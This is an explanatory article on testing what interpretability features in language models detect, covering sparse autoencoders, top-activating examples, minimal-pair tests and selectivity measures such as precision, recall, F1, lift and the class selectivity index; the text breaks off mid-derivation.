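# Testing what an interpretability feature detects: top-activating examples, selectivity and rarity of activation

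## What is a feature, and what does testing it by its inputs mean?

A feature is a unit or direction inside a neural network that has a numerical value on each piece of text the network processes. One feature may have high values on Arabic script, another on DNA sequences, and another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Features form during training, so researchers have to work out what each one detects, usually by collecting the text on which its value is highest and looking for what the passages have in common. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

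### Tokens, activations and neurons

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and sometimes single bytes. The language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes at every position how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at each token also depends on the tokens before it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

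The numbers a model computes between its input and its output are its internal activations. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP. It multiplies the incoming vector by a set of learned weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result, which in the original transformer replaces negative values with zero. The result is one number per token, the neuron's activation. Attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, so this number can depend on context. For example, a neuron may be active on commas in French text but not in English text.

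### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons can be named after the one recognisable pattern they respond to, but many respond to a mixture of patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single pattern is called monosemantic. The distinction is partly a matter of judgement because, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out, it depends on what one counts as a single property.

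The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, with the directions overlapping. This works when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first feature is on when $h$ is positive, and the second is on when $h$ is negative. This reading fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens once in ten thousand tokens if each is independently on for one token in a hundred. The decoding has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout of $h$ recovers only half of each feature's variance,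 however rare the features are. In a full-sized network, superposition would make each neuron take part in many unrelated features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and a polysemantic neuron does not prove it. Shi and colleagues show that two features can lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause. One example is a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common patterns that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training for next-token prediction favours the mixed neuron. Whichever cause is at work, a single neuron is often the wrong thing to name when someone is trying to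 interpret the model.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and those directions are the features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. In their notation $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at one token, and the encoder computes the strength of feature $i$ as

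$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The product $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activation vector points in the direction that the encoder has learned for this feature. The constant $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ sets how strong the match must be, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. On most tokens the outcome is exactly zero; where it is positive, the feature fires. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

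$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Each active feature contributes its own direction $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$, scaled by its strength, on top of a fixed vector $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } (E + \lambda A), \qquad E = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad A = \sum_i \|\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\|_2 \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

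where the average runs over tokens and $j$ runs over the entries of the vector. The term $E$ is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, so it is small when the dictionary has captured what was in the activations. The term $A$ adds a cost for all feature activity, which favours reconstructions that use few features, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for that. Multiplying by the length of the decoder direction closes a loophole. Without it, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the cost and make nothing sparser.

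An SAE usually has more features than the vector has entries, so without the penalty on activity it could simply copy its input to its output, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token.

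Newer designs achieve sparsity in other ways. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews designs including the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the K strongest features on a token and sets the rest to zero, and the JumpReLU autoencoder, which zeroes every value below a learned threshold. The design affects testing because it determines what counts as firing. A plain ReLU keeps faint positive values that a JumpReLU would zero, and a feature's faint activations are often the hardest to explain.

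### Features arrive without names

Training produces a numbered list of directions, and nothing in the loss refers to their meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in the largest Claude dictionary was just number 31,164,353 until somebody looked at the text that activated it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes SAE features as unlabelled variables whose meaning researchers have to infer afterwards.

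The word "feature" causes some confusion because papers use it differently. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a property of the text that most people would recognise, such as being in French, and note that the field has no agreed definition. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly uses it for the learned unit. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, uses "feature" only for the number and "concept" for the property of the input. This distinction is useful because we need to test whether a particular number tracks a particular property.

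In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as one whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is also causally relevant to it. These two requirements call for different evidence. Input evidence shows which texts activate the feature, and researchers collect it by running text through the model and recording the activations. Output evidence shows what changes when researchers alter the feature, for instance by setting it to zero or holding it at a high value while the model writes.

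Liu and Deng connect the two kinds of evidence to the two halves of the autoencoder. The encoder weights determine when a feature activates, and the decoder weights determine what it then adds to the model's computation. A feature's inputs and its effect can have different meanings. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war. The feature makes sense only when the two meanings are combined, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Such mismatches seem to be common. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports different input and output meanings for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both.

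Reading a feature's strongest examples and measuring how selectively and how rarely it fires can show what the feature detects. These methods only give evidence about the feature's inputs, so showing what the model does with the feature also requires an intervention.

### Three questions about a closing bracket

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found a feature for the closing square bracket in an early layer of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from OpenAI. They also found a feature that fires on tokens inside square brackets, and traced how the closing-bracket feature suppresses it. This suppression is an effect of the closing-bracket feature, so a list of passages with highlighted brackets would not reveal it. Testing a feature by its inputs involves three separate questions. Suppose a researcher has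 the twenty passages on which a feature like the closing-bracket one fires most strongly, each with its peak on a closing square bracket.

*What pattern appears when the feature fires strongly?* The natural answer is "a closing square bracket", but at this stage that is only a hypothesis, because twenty passages will usually fit several descriptions. If they all come from program code, "the end of a list" fits equally well. If they come from encyclopedia articles, so does "the end of a footnote marker". "Any closing bracket" fits both sets and also predicts that the feature will fire on round brackets. The position of the peak matters too, since a feature for text inside brackets would bring up much the same passages but activate on the words between the brackets.

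To test whether the feature fires on anything else, the researcher goes through its firings at every strength, including weak ones, and calculates what share fall on a closing square bracket. This share is the feature's precision. If the rest fall on full stops and Korean text, the feature is polysemantic, and the top twenty examples did not show this because one of its patterns happened to produce all the highest values. Because top examples can mislead in this way, Bricken and colleagues took more care over this property, which they call specificity, than over any other.

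To test whether a feature fires whenever its pattern appears, the researcher has to start from the text. For a feature thought to detect closing square brackets, the researcher finds every closing square bracket in a corpus and measures the share on which the feature is active, which is its recall. As Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) observe in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, no number of activating examples can show this, because they exclude every passage on which the feature stays at zero.

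The last two questions can have very different answers for the same feature. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 closing square brackets and the feature fires on 500 tokens, 480 of which are those brackets. Then 96% of the tokens it fires on are brackets, but it misses 520 of the brackets. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is a real example. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. In a random sample of text, however, the feature failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

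How a feature fails can suggest a better description. Gurnee and colleagues, writing about neurons, take frequent firing outside the pattern, with few misses, as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic or responds to a more general property than the one tested. A bracket feature that also fires on round and curly brackets may be a feature for closing brackets of all kinds. Few stray firings and many misses suggest a more specific property, perhaps closing brackets in code. In both cases a new description could turn a poor score into a good one without any change to the feature, so these checks assess a feature together with a description.

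A neuron is part of the model, so if it doesn't fit its description, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation to something in the model, so a mismatch can have two causes. If a feature described as detecting brackets stays at zero on half of them, the researcher may have described it too broadly, or the autoencoder may have learned a patchy version of something that the model represents consistently. Tian and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell these causes apart with a test that relies on a written description.

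## How are top-activating examples collected and read?

A description of a feature usually starts from a short list of passages, and each step in preparing that list can hide something about the feature. The procedure is the same for neurons and SAE features. A program runs a corpus through the model, records the feature's activation on every token and keeps the passages with the highest peaks. It then drops near-duplicates, cuts each passage down to a window around its peak and colours the tokens by activation strength.

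### From the corpus to the dashboard

The corpus is usually web text. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) used the English part of C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) added a large collection of chatbot conversations, which web pages mostly lack. The examples can only come from the corpus, so if a feature detects closing brackets in program code and the corpus has no code, the list will contain the nearest thing available, perhaps footnote markers. A reader can't tell from that list that the feature detects something else.

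A top-activating example is only the strongest one in the text that was searched, so the amount of text matters too. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, searched 10 million tokens. A pattern that occurs once in every 100 million tokens has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of that size. The researchers also trained a model to write activating text from scratch. For about 30% of the 512 SAE features they tested, the model's best passage activated the feature more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens.

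Storing every activation is impractical. A dictionary of 131,000 features, the size used in that study, produces 1.3 trillion values over 10 million tokens, nearly all of them zero. Programs can keep a running shortlist of top examples for each feature, and some apply a cut-off. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept only features with activations above 15 and at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens. In their own dictionary of 16,384 features, 99.8% fired at least once but only 5,319 passed the filter. They call the features that passed interpretable, but a feature with naturally small activations would fail the filter no matter what it detects.

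Researchers usually rank excerpts by peak activation, the feature's highest value on any one token. Kopf and colleagues rank by the mean over a 512-token excerpt, which can give a very different list. Suppose a feature reaches 20 on one closing bracket in an excerpt and is zero on every other token, giving a mean of about 0.04. Another excerpt where the same feature has a faint value of 0.5 on every token would rank far higher, with a mean of 0.5. Ranking by the mean suits features for a topic or a language, but it can rank the clearest examples of a punctuation feature low.

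Web text contains many near-duplicates, so copies of one licence text or cookie notice can fill the whole list of top-activating examples. Overlapping windows can also cause repeats. De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut their corpus into 64-token windows that start every 32 tokens, so almost every token falls into two windows and could appear in the list twice. Removing duplicates solves this, but a strict filter can mislead when a feature really does respond to one licence text, because it leaves a single copy of that text followed by passages of other kinds that activate the feature less strongly.

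The window determines how much context the reader sees. In a model that predicts the next token, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the cause of a peak activation must be in the peak token or the text before it. A short window may cut off the relevant part. For example, a feature that fires only at the end of long asides will look like a plain bracket feature in a 64-token window if the opening bracket is 200 tokens back. If the program feeds the model only the window instead of the whole document, a feature that needs distant context may not fire at all.

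Colouring the tokens requires a scale. Shading relative to the feature's overall maximum makes weak passages look pale, while shading relative to each passage's own maximum makes weak passages look as convincing as strong ones. Kopf and colleagues show their excerpts to a language model, so they use square brackets instead of colour and mark every positive token above the 90th percentile of its excerpt. In a 512-token excerpt, this can mark about 51 tokens, some with activations far below the peak.

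A longer list of passages is more likely to include a polysemantic feature's second pattern. But any list sorted from the top leaves out the weaker activations, which may fit a different description.

A dashboard shows a feature's top-activating examples and related data on one page. Bricken and colleagues published a browser for their features with their paper in October 2023. Neuronpedia, a public website, now hosts data on millions of features from many models. For each feature, it shows the top activating tokens with their values, a histogram of activation density, and a description written by a language model. The description is convenient, but it is only one interpretation of activating examples, so it is better to read the examples first.

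### Sorting the examples into clusters

A quick way to start reading a list of passages is to ignore the context and write the peak tokens in a column. If the same word appears every time, the feature may detect a single token. Different words with the same grammatical role suggest a word class. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of features that fire unusually often, lists part of speech as one of its classes. Commas, full stops and brackets suggest punctuation. If the tokens seem unrelated but every passage is about baseball, the feature may detect a topic. A feature that detects French would have no clear peak, because the colour would cover most of the passage.

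In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) turned similar distinctions into three scales when they chose 205 SAE features for a benchmark. Vocabulary diversity ranges from features that fire on a single word to features that fire on many related concepts. Locality ranges from features that fire sharply on one token to features whose activation spreads over a paragraph. The third scale is activation density. Each scale has three levels, and they found at least two features for each of the 27 combinations. A narrow vocabulary therefore doesn't guarantee a sharp peak, so the two properties need separate checks.

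In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) compared two ways of grouping features from GPT-2 Small by the tokens that occur near their strong activations. The first method drew a graph of these tokens for each feature, linking any two that appear close together, and grouped features with similar graphs. The groups included punctuation-heavy patterns, languages and scripts, and code-like templates. The second method used only token counts and produced purer groups overall. The probe text was synthetic and the categories were rough, but the result suggests that simple counting is a good start.

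### Features for a single token

The one-token cluster is the easiest to count automatically. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a 2026 study, analysed 3.5 million features in five models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million in six models and give an exact definition. They take a feature's twenty top activating tokens from Neuronpedia and compute

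$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{n}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, and $n$ is how many of the twenty places the most frequent token takes, ignoring capital letters and a leading space. A feature qualifies if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its token is a complete word, meaning it begins with a space. For example, if the two highest activations are 10 and 6.5, and "Monday" takes 14 of the twenty places, the gap is 0.35 and the purity is 0.7, so the feature qualifies.

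The count depends heavily on these rules. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features meet the thresholds for gap and purity, but only 364 also meet the complete-word rule. That rule excludes most closing brackets, which usually follow the previous character without a space. Taken literally, the gap rule excludes a feature that fires equally strongly on every "Monday", because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are then the same. A gap of 0.3 is also weak evidence by itself, since the 99th percentile in the paper's random baseline is 0.77.

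Of the 364 features, 91% are in Layer 0, the first layer, where attention has had little chance to mix in other tokens. Cho and colleagues report the 364 as 1.48%, but they divide by the size of one layer's dictionary. The 364 make up about 0.12% of all 294,912 features in the twelve layers. The paper's 1.48% compares with 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B, two larger models from Google, on the same measure.

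Both studies found a gap of about 46-fold between two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope for Google's models and Llama Scope for Meta's. Part of the gap seems to come from the detection method. Cho and colleagues explain that the Llama Scope autoencoders were converted from TopK to JumpReLU, which changed the distribution of activations so that almost no features met the thresholds. When they looked instead for features whose decoder direction lines up with the model's own vector for one token, they found 2,872 in Llama Scope, all of which fired on the expected token at least once. The underlying models also differ, so the gap is weak evidence of how many single-token features each model needs.

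*Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason why these features form. Common words and word pairs appear in training text far more often than any particular long context, so an autoencoder gains a lot by learning them. The post also found that GPT-2 Small's internal vectors are often close to those produced by the last three tokens alone. It describes features that fire almost exclusively on one token as "a significant portion" of public SAEs, which is hard to reconcile with 0.12%. Even the loosest thresholds that Cho and colleagues tried yield 7,171 features in GPT-2 Small, or 2.4%. The two sources probably define single-token features differently.

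### Closing brackets: four readings of the same list

When several descriptions fit the same list, the reader needs new text to choose between them. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in just one respect, chosen so that the descriptions predict different activations. For example, the earlier feature whose strongest examples all peak on a closing square bracket might detect that one character, any closing bracket, the end of an aside, or the end of a citation. The table shows where the feature should fire under each description.

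| Token to check | One character | Any closing bracket | End of an aside | End of a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "]" in "scores = [4, 7]" | yes | yes | no | no |
| ")" in "scores = (4, 7)" | no | yes | no | no |
| "]" in "the king [then aged nine]" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| second dash in "the king – then aged nine –" | no | no | yes | no |
| "]" in "as others have found [12]" | yes | yes | no | yes |
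| ")" in "as others have found (Lee, 2019)" | no | yes | no | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the shape of the bracket. The two rows about the king keep the aside but replace the brackets with dashes. If the corpus is an encyclopedia, most of the top examples may look like the fifth row, where three of the four readings agree. More examples of that kind wouldn't help distinguish those three readings.

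A feature that seems to detect a single character may instead detect a token, in which case its description should name the token. Many tokenisers store combinations such as "])" or "]," as single tokens, so a feature may fire on a bracket that stands alone and stay at zero on one merged with a comma. Features also often respond to both types of bracket at different strengths, such as 12 on the square bracket and 3 on the round one, so it is worth testing several pairs of each kind.

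### Plural nouns: number or spelling?

Suppose a feature activates most strongly on "dogs", "cars", "ideas" and "walls". It might detect plurals, or it might detect a final "-s". Most English plurals end in "-s", so even a long list of top examples can fit both readings.

| Text | Plural noun? | Ends in "-s"? |
|---|---|---|
| the dog / the dogs | no / yes | no / yes |
| the child / the children | no / yes | no / no |
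| one sheep / two sheep | no / yes | no / no |
| she runs | no | yes |
| his | no | yes |

The dog pair can't distinguish a feature for number from a feature for spelling, because both change together. "Children" is plural without the "-s", so a feature for number should fire on it and a feature for spelling should not. "Sheep" is a stricter test because the word is identical in both texts and only the word before it gives the number. "Runs" and "his" test the reverse, since they end in "-s" without being plural. "Runs" needs care, though, because it can be a plural noun after "the".

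Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found neurons that look like plural detectors without starting from top-activating examples. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they studied how Pythia-1b, a small open language model, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They scored neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, then tested the candidates by changing their activations. This gave a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, with ten of the neurons acting at the subject noun.

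To find out what those ten neurons respond to, they assembled 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, along with 144 verbs, adjectives, adverbs and function words, and placed each word right after "The" at the start of a document. The neurons' mean activations were between 1.01 and 3.55 on plural nouns, between −0.12 and −0.08 on singular nouns, and between −0.11 and 0.01 on the other words. (Activations in this model can be slightly negative.) Six of the ten had a larger difference in activation between plural and singular nouns than any other neuron in their layer.

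This is strong evidence that the neurons distinguish ordinary plurals from singulars, but it doesn't show whether they respond to number or to spelling. Yao and colleagues wrote 95 of the pairs by hand and built the other 352 from words ending in "-s" in Wikipedia text. At least 79% of the plurals therefore end in "-s", and the paper gives no separate average for irregular ones. "Sheep" would not have helped separate number from spelling in this set-up, because "The sheep" can be singular or plural.

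Non-plural words ending in "-s" would test the spelling interpretation, but the paper does not report how many of the 144 other words end in "-s". The averages allow a rough check. One neuron in layer 5 has a mean activation of 3.31 on plurals and −0.105 on the other words. If five of the 144 had activated it as strongly as a plural noun, the mean for the other words would have risen to about 0.01. So almost none of them did, either because the neuron does not respond to the "-s" on a verb or because the list had hardly any verbs ending in "-s".

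The causal experiments have the same gap. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, and the circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. But all forty plural subjects in those sentences end in "-s", as do the plurals of the thirteen new nouns in another test, such as "lawyer" and "nurse". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 100 to 200 neurons control agreement in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, but its example subjects ("parents", "athletes", "secretaries") are regular plurals too. The safest description of the ten Pythia neurons is "plural nouns ending in -s". Measuring their average activation on irregular plurals and on words like "his" would do much to settle the question.

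### Several descriptions for one feature

Minimal pairs help to choose between readings of a single pattern. If the list mixes several patterns, any single description will be vague or will leave something out. The method of Kopf and colleagues, called PRISM, allows a feature to have more than one description. It works as follows:

1. Take the excerpts whose mean activation is in the top 1% and sample 1,000 of them, spread evenly over that range.
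2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and divide the vectors into five clusters.
3. Give a language model the twenty strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the active tokens in brackets, and have it describe what they share.
4. Measure how similar the five descriptions are to one another. Low similarity suggests a polysemantic feature.

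Earlier work had labelled a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. For another feature, nearly all the descriptions mention units of time. PRISM always uses five clusters, so a feature with one clear pattern gets five versions of the same description.

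The benefit is clearest for neurons. Kopf and colleagues scored each description by how well the feature's activation separates new text written to fit the description from ordinary text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for an earlier method that writes only one. Picking the best of five raises the score by itself, though, because the best of five descriptions assigned at random from other neurons still scored 0.65. The average PRISM description scored 0.65 too, about the same as the earlier method. For SAE features, even the best of five reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma Scope.

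Two design choices may contribute to the weak result on SAE features. Ranking excerpts by mean activation can miss those where the feature fires on only one token. The embedding also reflects the whole excerpt's topic, so PRISM could separate a closing-bracket feature's excerpts into code, encyclopedia articles and legal documents, making the feature look polysemantic.

Liu and colleagues avoid the second problem by clustering conditions instead of passages. A language model writes one broad explanation from the top examples, another splits it into single conditions, and the system groups conditions with similar meanings. It then revises each group's description based on how well that description predicts the neuron's activations. On average, they found between 2.2 and 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and between 4.5 and 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. These numbers depend on how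 finely the explanation is split, so they are not a direct count of what the neuron responds to.

### Writing activating text instead of searching for it

A corpus search can't go beyond the corpus. The alternative is to write text that activates the feature, and one way to do this is to start from an existing passage and change it token by token. Graham and colleagues build on a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, which looks for a text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

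$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation and $p_i$ is the probability that the language model gives to token $i$. The second term rewards natural-sounding text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At each step the method uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the activation, tries some of them, and keeps the best candidate for each of several values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at zero, the result can be gibberish that activates the feature very strongly but is useless to a reader.

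Graham and colleagues added two ways to keep the text readable. Either a language model periodically rewrites the candidates, or the program freezes the tokens with the highest activations, along with a few random ones, and a second model fills in the rest. The search can still take shortcuts, such as inserting a word that the feature responds to regardless of its meaning, but a shortcut may be informative. If a search for a supposed plural feature kept inserting "his", that would be good evidence that the feature responds to spelling.

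De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a language model to do the writing. They start from a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and give it a direction $v$, such as the encoder direction of an SAE feature. It writes a text $x$, and the original model reads the text. The basic score is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\left(v, h_t(x)\right)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's internal vector at token $t$. The score is high if the vector at some token points almost the same way as $v$. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring texts more likely. Once trained, the writer is cheap to use. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation took 280 times as much computing time per direction as generating 64 texts this way. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

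For 89% of the 512 SAE features, at least one of the writer's first eight texts activated the feature, while 6.5% of features did not fire on any of 64 attempts. Many of the failures involved features that depend on position or layout. The writer failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of topic features. A bracket feature that depends on the bracket's position in a list could easily be one of those the writer fails to activate.

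The generated texts activated features more strongly than corpus examples did, but they led to worse descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the generated texts, then had a judge use the description to pick out new passages that activate the feature. The judge found 38% of them, compared with 71% when the description came from corpus examples. The generated texts were too similar to one another because the training rewards only the closest match, not variety. Choosing the most varied of the generated texts didn't close the gap.

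## How is selectivity measured?

Minimal pairs test a description on a handful of sentences. To measure how well it fits a whole corpus, a researcher needs the feature's activation on every token and a label for each token that is 1 if the supposed pattern is present and 0 if it isn't. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) reviewed evaluation methods from 19 studies and found that almost all of them compare activations with labels in this way. The methods differ in where the labels come from and in the formula used to calculate the score. The formula matters a great deal, because the same feature can score 0.48 on one measure and 0.995 on another.

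### Precision, recall, F1 and lift

In a constructed example, a corpus has 1,000,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are closing brackets. A feature fires at strength 5 on 4,800 of the brackets and on 1,200 other tokens, and is zero everywhere else.

| | Closing bracket | Other token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 4,800 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Feature is zero | 5,200 | 988,800 | 994,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

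Precision divides the hits by the top row's total, and recall divides them by the first column's total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{4{,}800}{6{,}000} = 0.80, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4{,}800}{10{,}000} = 0.48$$

F1 combines the two by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.48}{1.28} = 0.60$$

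F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A feature that fired only on a single bracket would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.0001. The ordinary average of these is 0.50, but F1 is only 0.0002. Some papers instead use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the hits by the number of tokens where the feature fires, the pattern is present, or both. For the earlier feature, that is 4,800 out of 11,200, or 0.43. F1 and IoU always rank features in the same order.

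Lift compares precision with the base rate, the share of all tokens that show the pattern:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{base rate}} = \frac{0.80}{0.01} = 80$$

A token on which this feature fires is 80 times as likely to be a closing bracket as a token picked at random, which is a lift of 80. A feature unrelated to brackets would have a lift of about 1. Lift can't exceed one divided by the base rate, so the maximum is 100 for closing brackets in this corpus and 2 for a pattern that occurs on half of all tokens. Lift also doesn't measure recall, the share of closing brackets on which the feature fires.

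High lift is weak evidence by itself. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compares the features of an SAE for a model of patients' disease histories with random features. On some measures of enrichment, which work much like lift, the random features had higher medians than the SAE features. But on a test of how well a written rule could predict when each feature fires, the random features had a median score of 0.22, compared with 0.70 for the SAE features.

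F1 is harder to game, but it can be misleading when someone searches a dictionary for the best-matching feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features from an image model to labelled attributes, such as the colour of a bird's underparts. A larger dictionary has more candidates, so one of them is more likely to match the labels by chance and inflate the best F1. The usual fix would be to choose the feature on one set of data and score it on another.

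Reporting precision and recall separately is useful even when F1 is available, because a description with low precision needs a different correction from one with low recall. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked at the sets of tokens that an SAE associates with each first letter. In the most common case, the set held almost every token starting with the letter (median recall 0.97) but was 2.7 times too large, which puts precision at roughly 36%. The SAE had learned something closer to "the letter is near the start", a sensible pattern that a human labeller might not think to test.

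### Correlation

Every measure so far requires a decision about what counts as firing. Pearson correlation avoids this by using the activation itself. If $a_i$ is the activation on token $i$, $c_i$ is the label, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

The bracket feature has a correlation $r$ of 0.62 with the labels. When a feature always activates at the same strength and both the feature and the pattern are rare, $r$ is close to the square root of precision times recall, which is also 0.62 here. Low precision or low recall therefore lowers $r$.

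Activation strength affects the correlation when it varies between tokens. Suppose the feature still reached 5 on the same 4,800 brackets but only 1 on the 1,200 other tokens. Precision, recall and F1 would not change, but the correlation would rise to 0.69 because the activations on other tokens would be weaker. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether weak activations affect the model's output.

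### The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index comes from neuroscience, where researchers used similar formulas to describe how strongly a brain cell prefers one stimulus. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, applied it to networks that sort images into classes. They averaged each unit's activation over the images in each class and computed

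$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the class with the highest average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average activation for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

For the bracket feature there are two classes, brackets and everything else. The average activation on brackets is $5 \times 0.48 = 2.4$. The average on other tokens is $5 \times 1{,}200 / 990{,}000$, or about 0.006. This gives

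$$\text{index} = \frac{2.4 - 0.006}{2.4 + 0.006} \approx 0.995$$

So a feature that misses more than half of all closing brackets and is wrong one in five times it fires still scores within half a percent of perfect.

A little algebra shows why. Write $R$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of non-brackets on which the feature fires. If the feature always fires at the same strength, the strength cancels and the index becomes

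$$\text{index} = \frac{R - f}{R + f}$$

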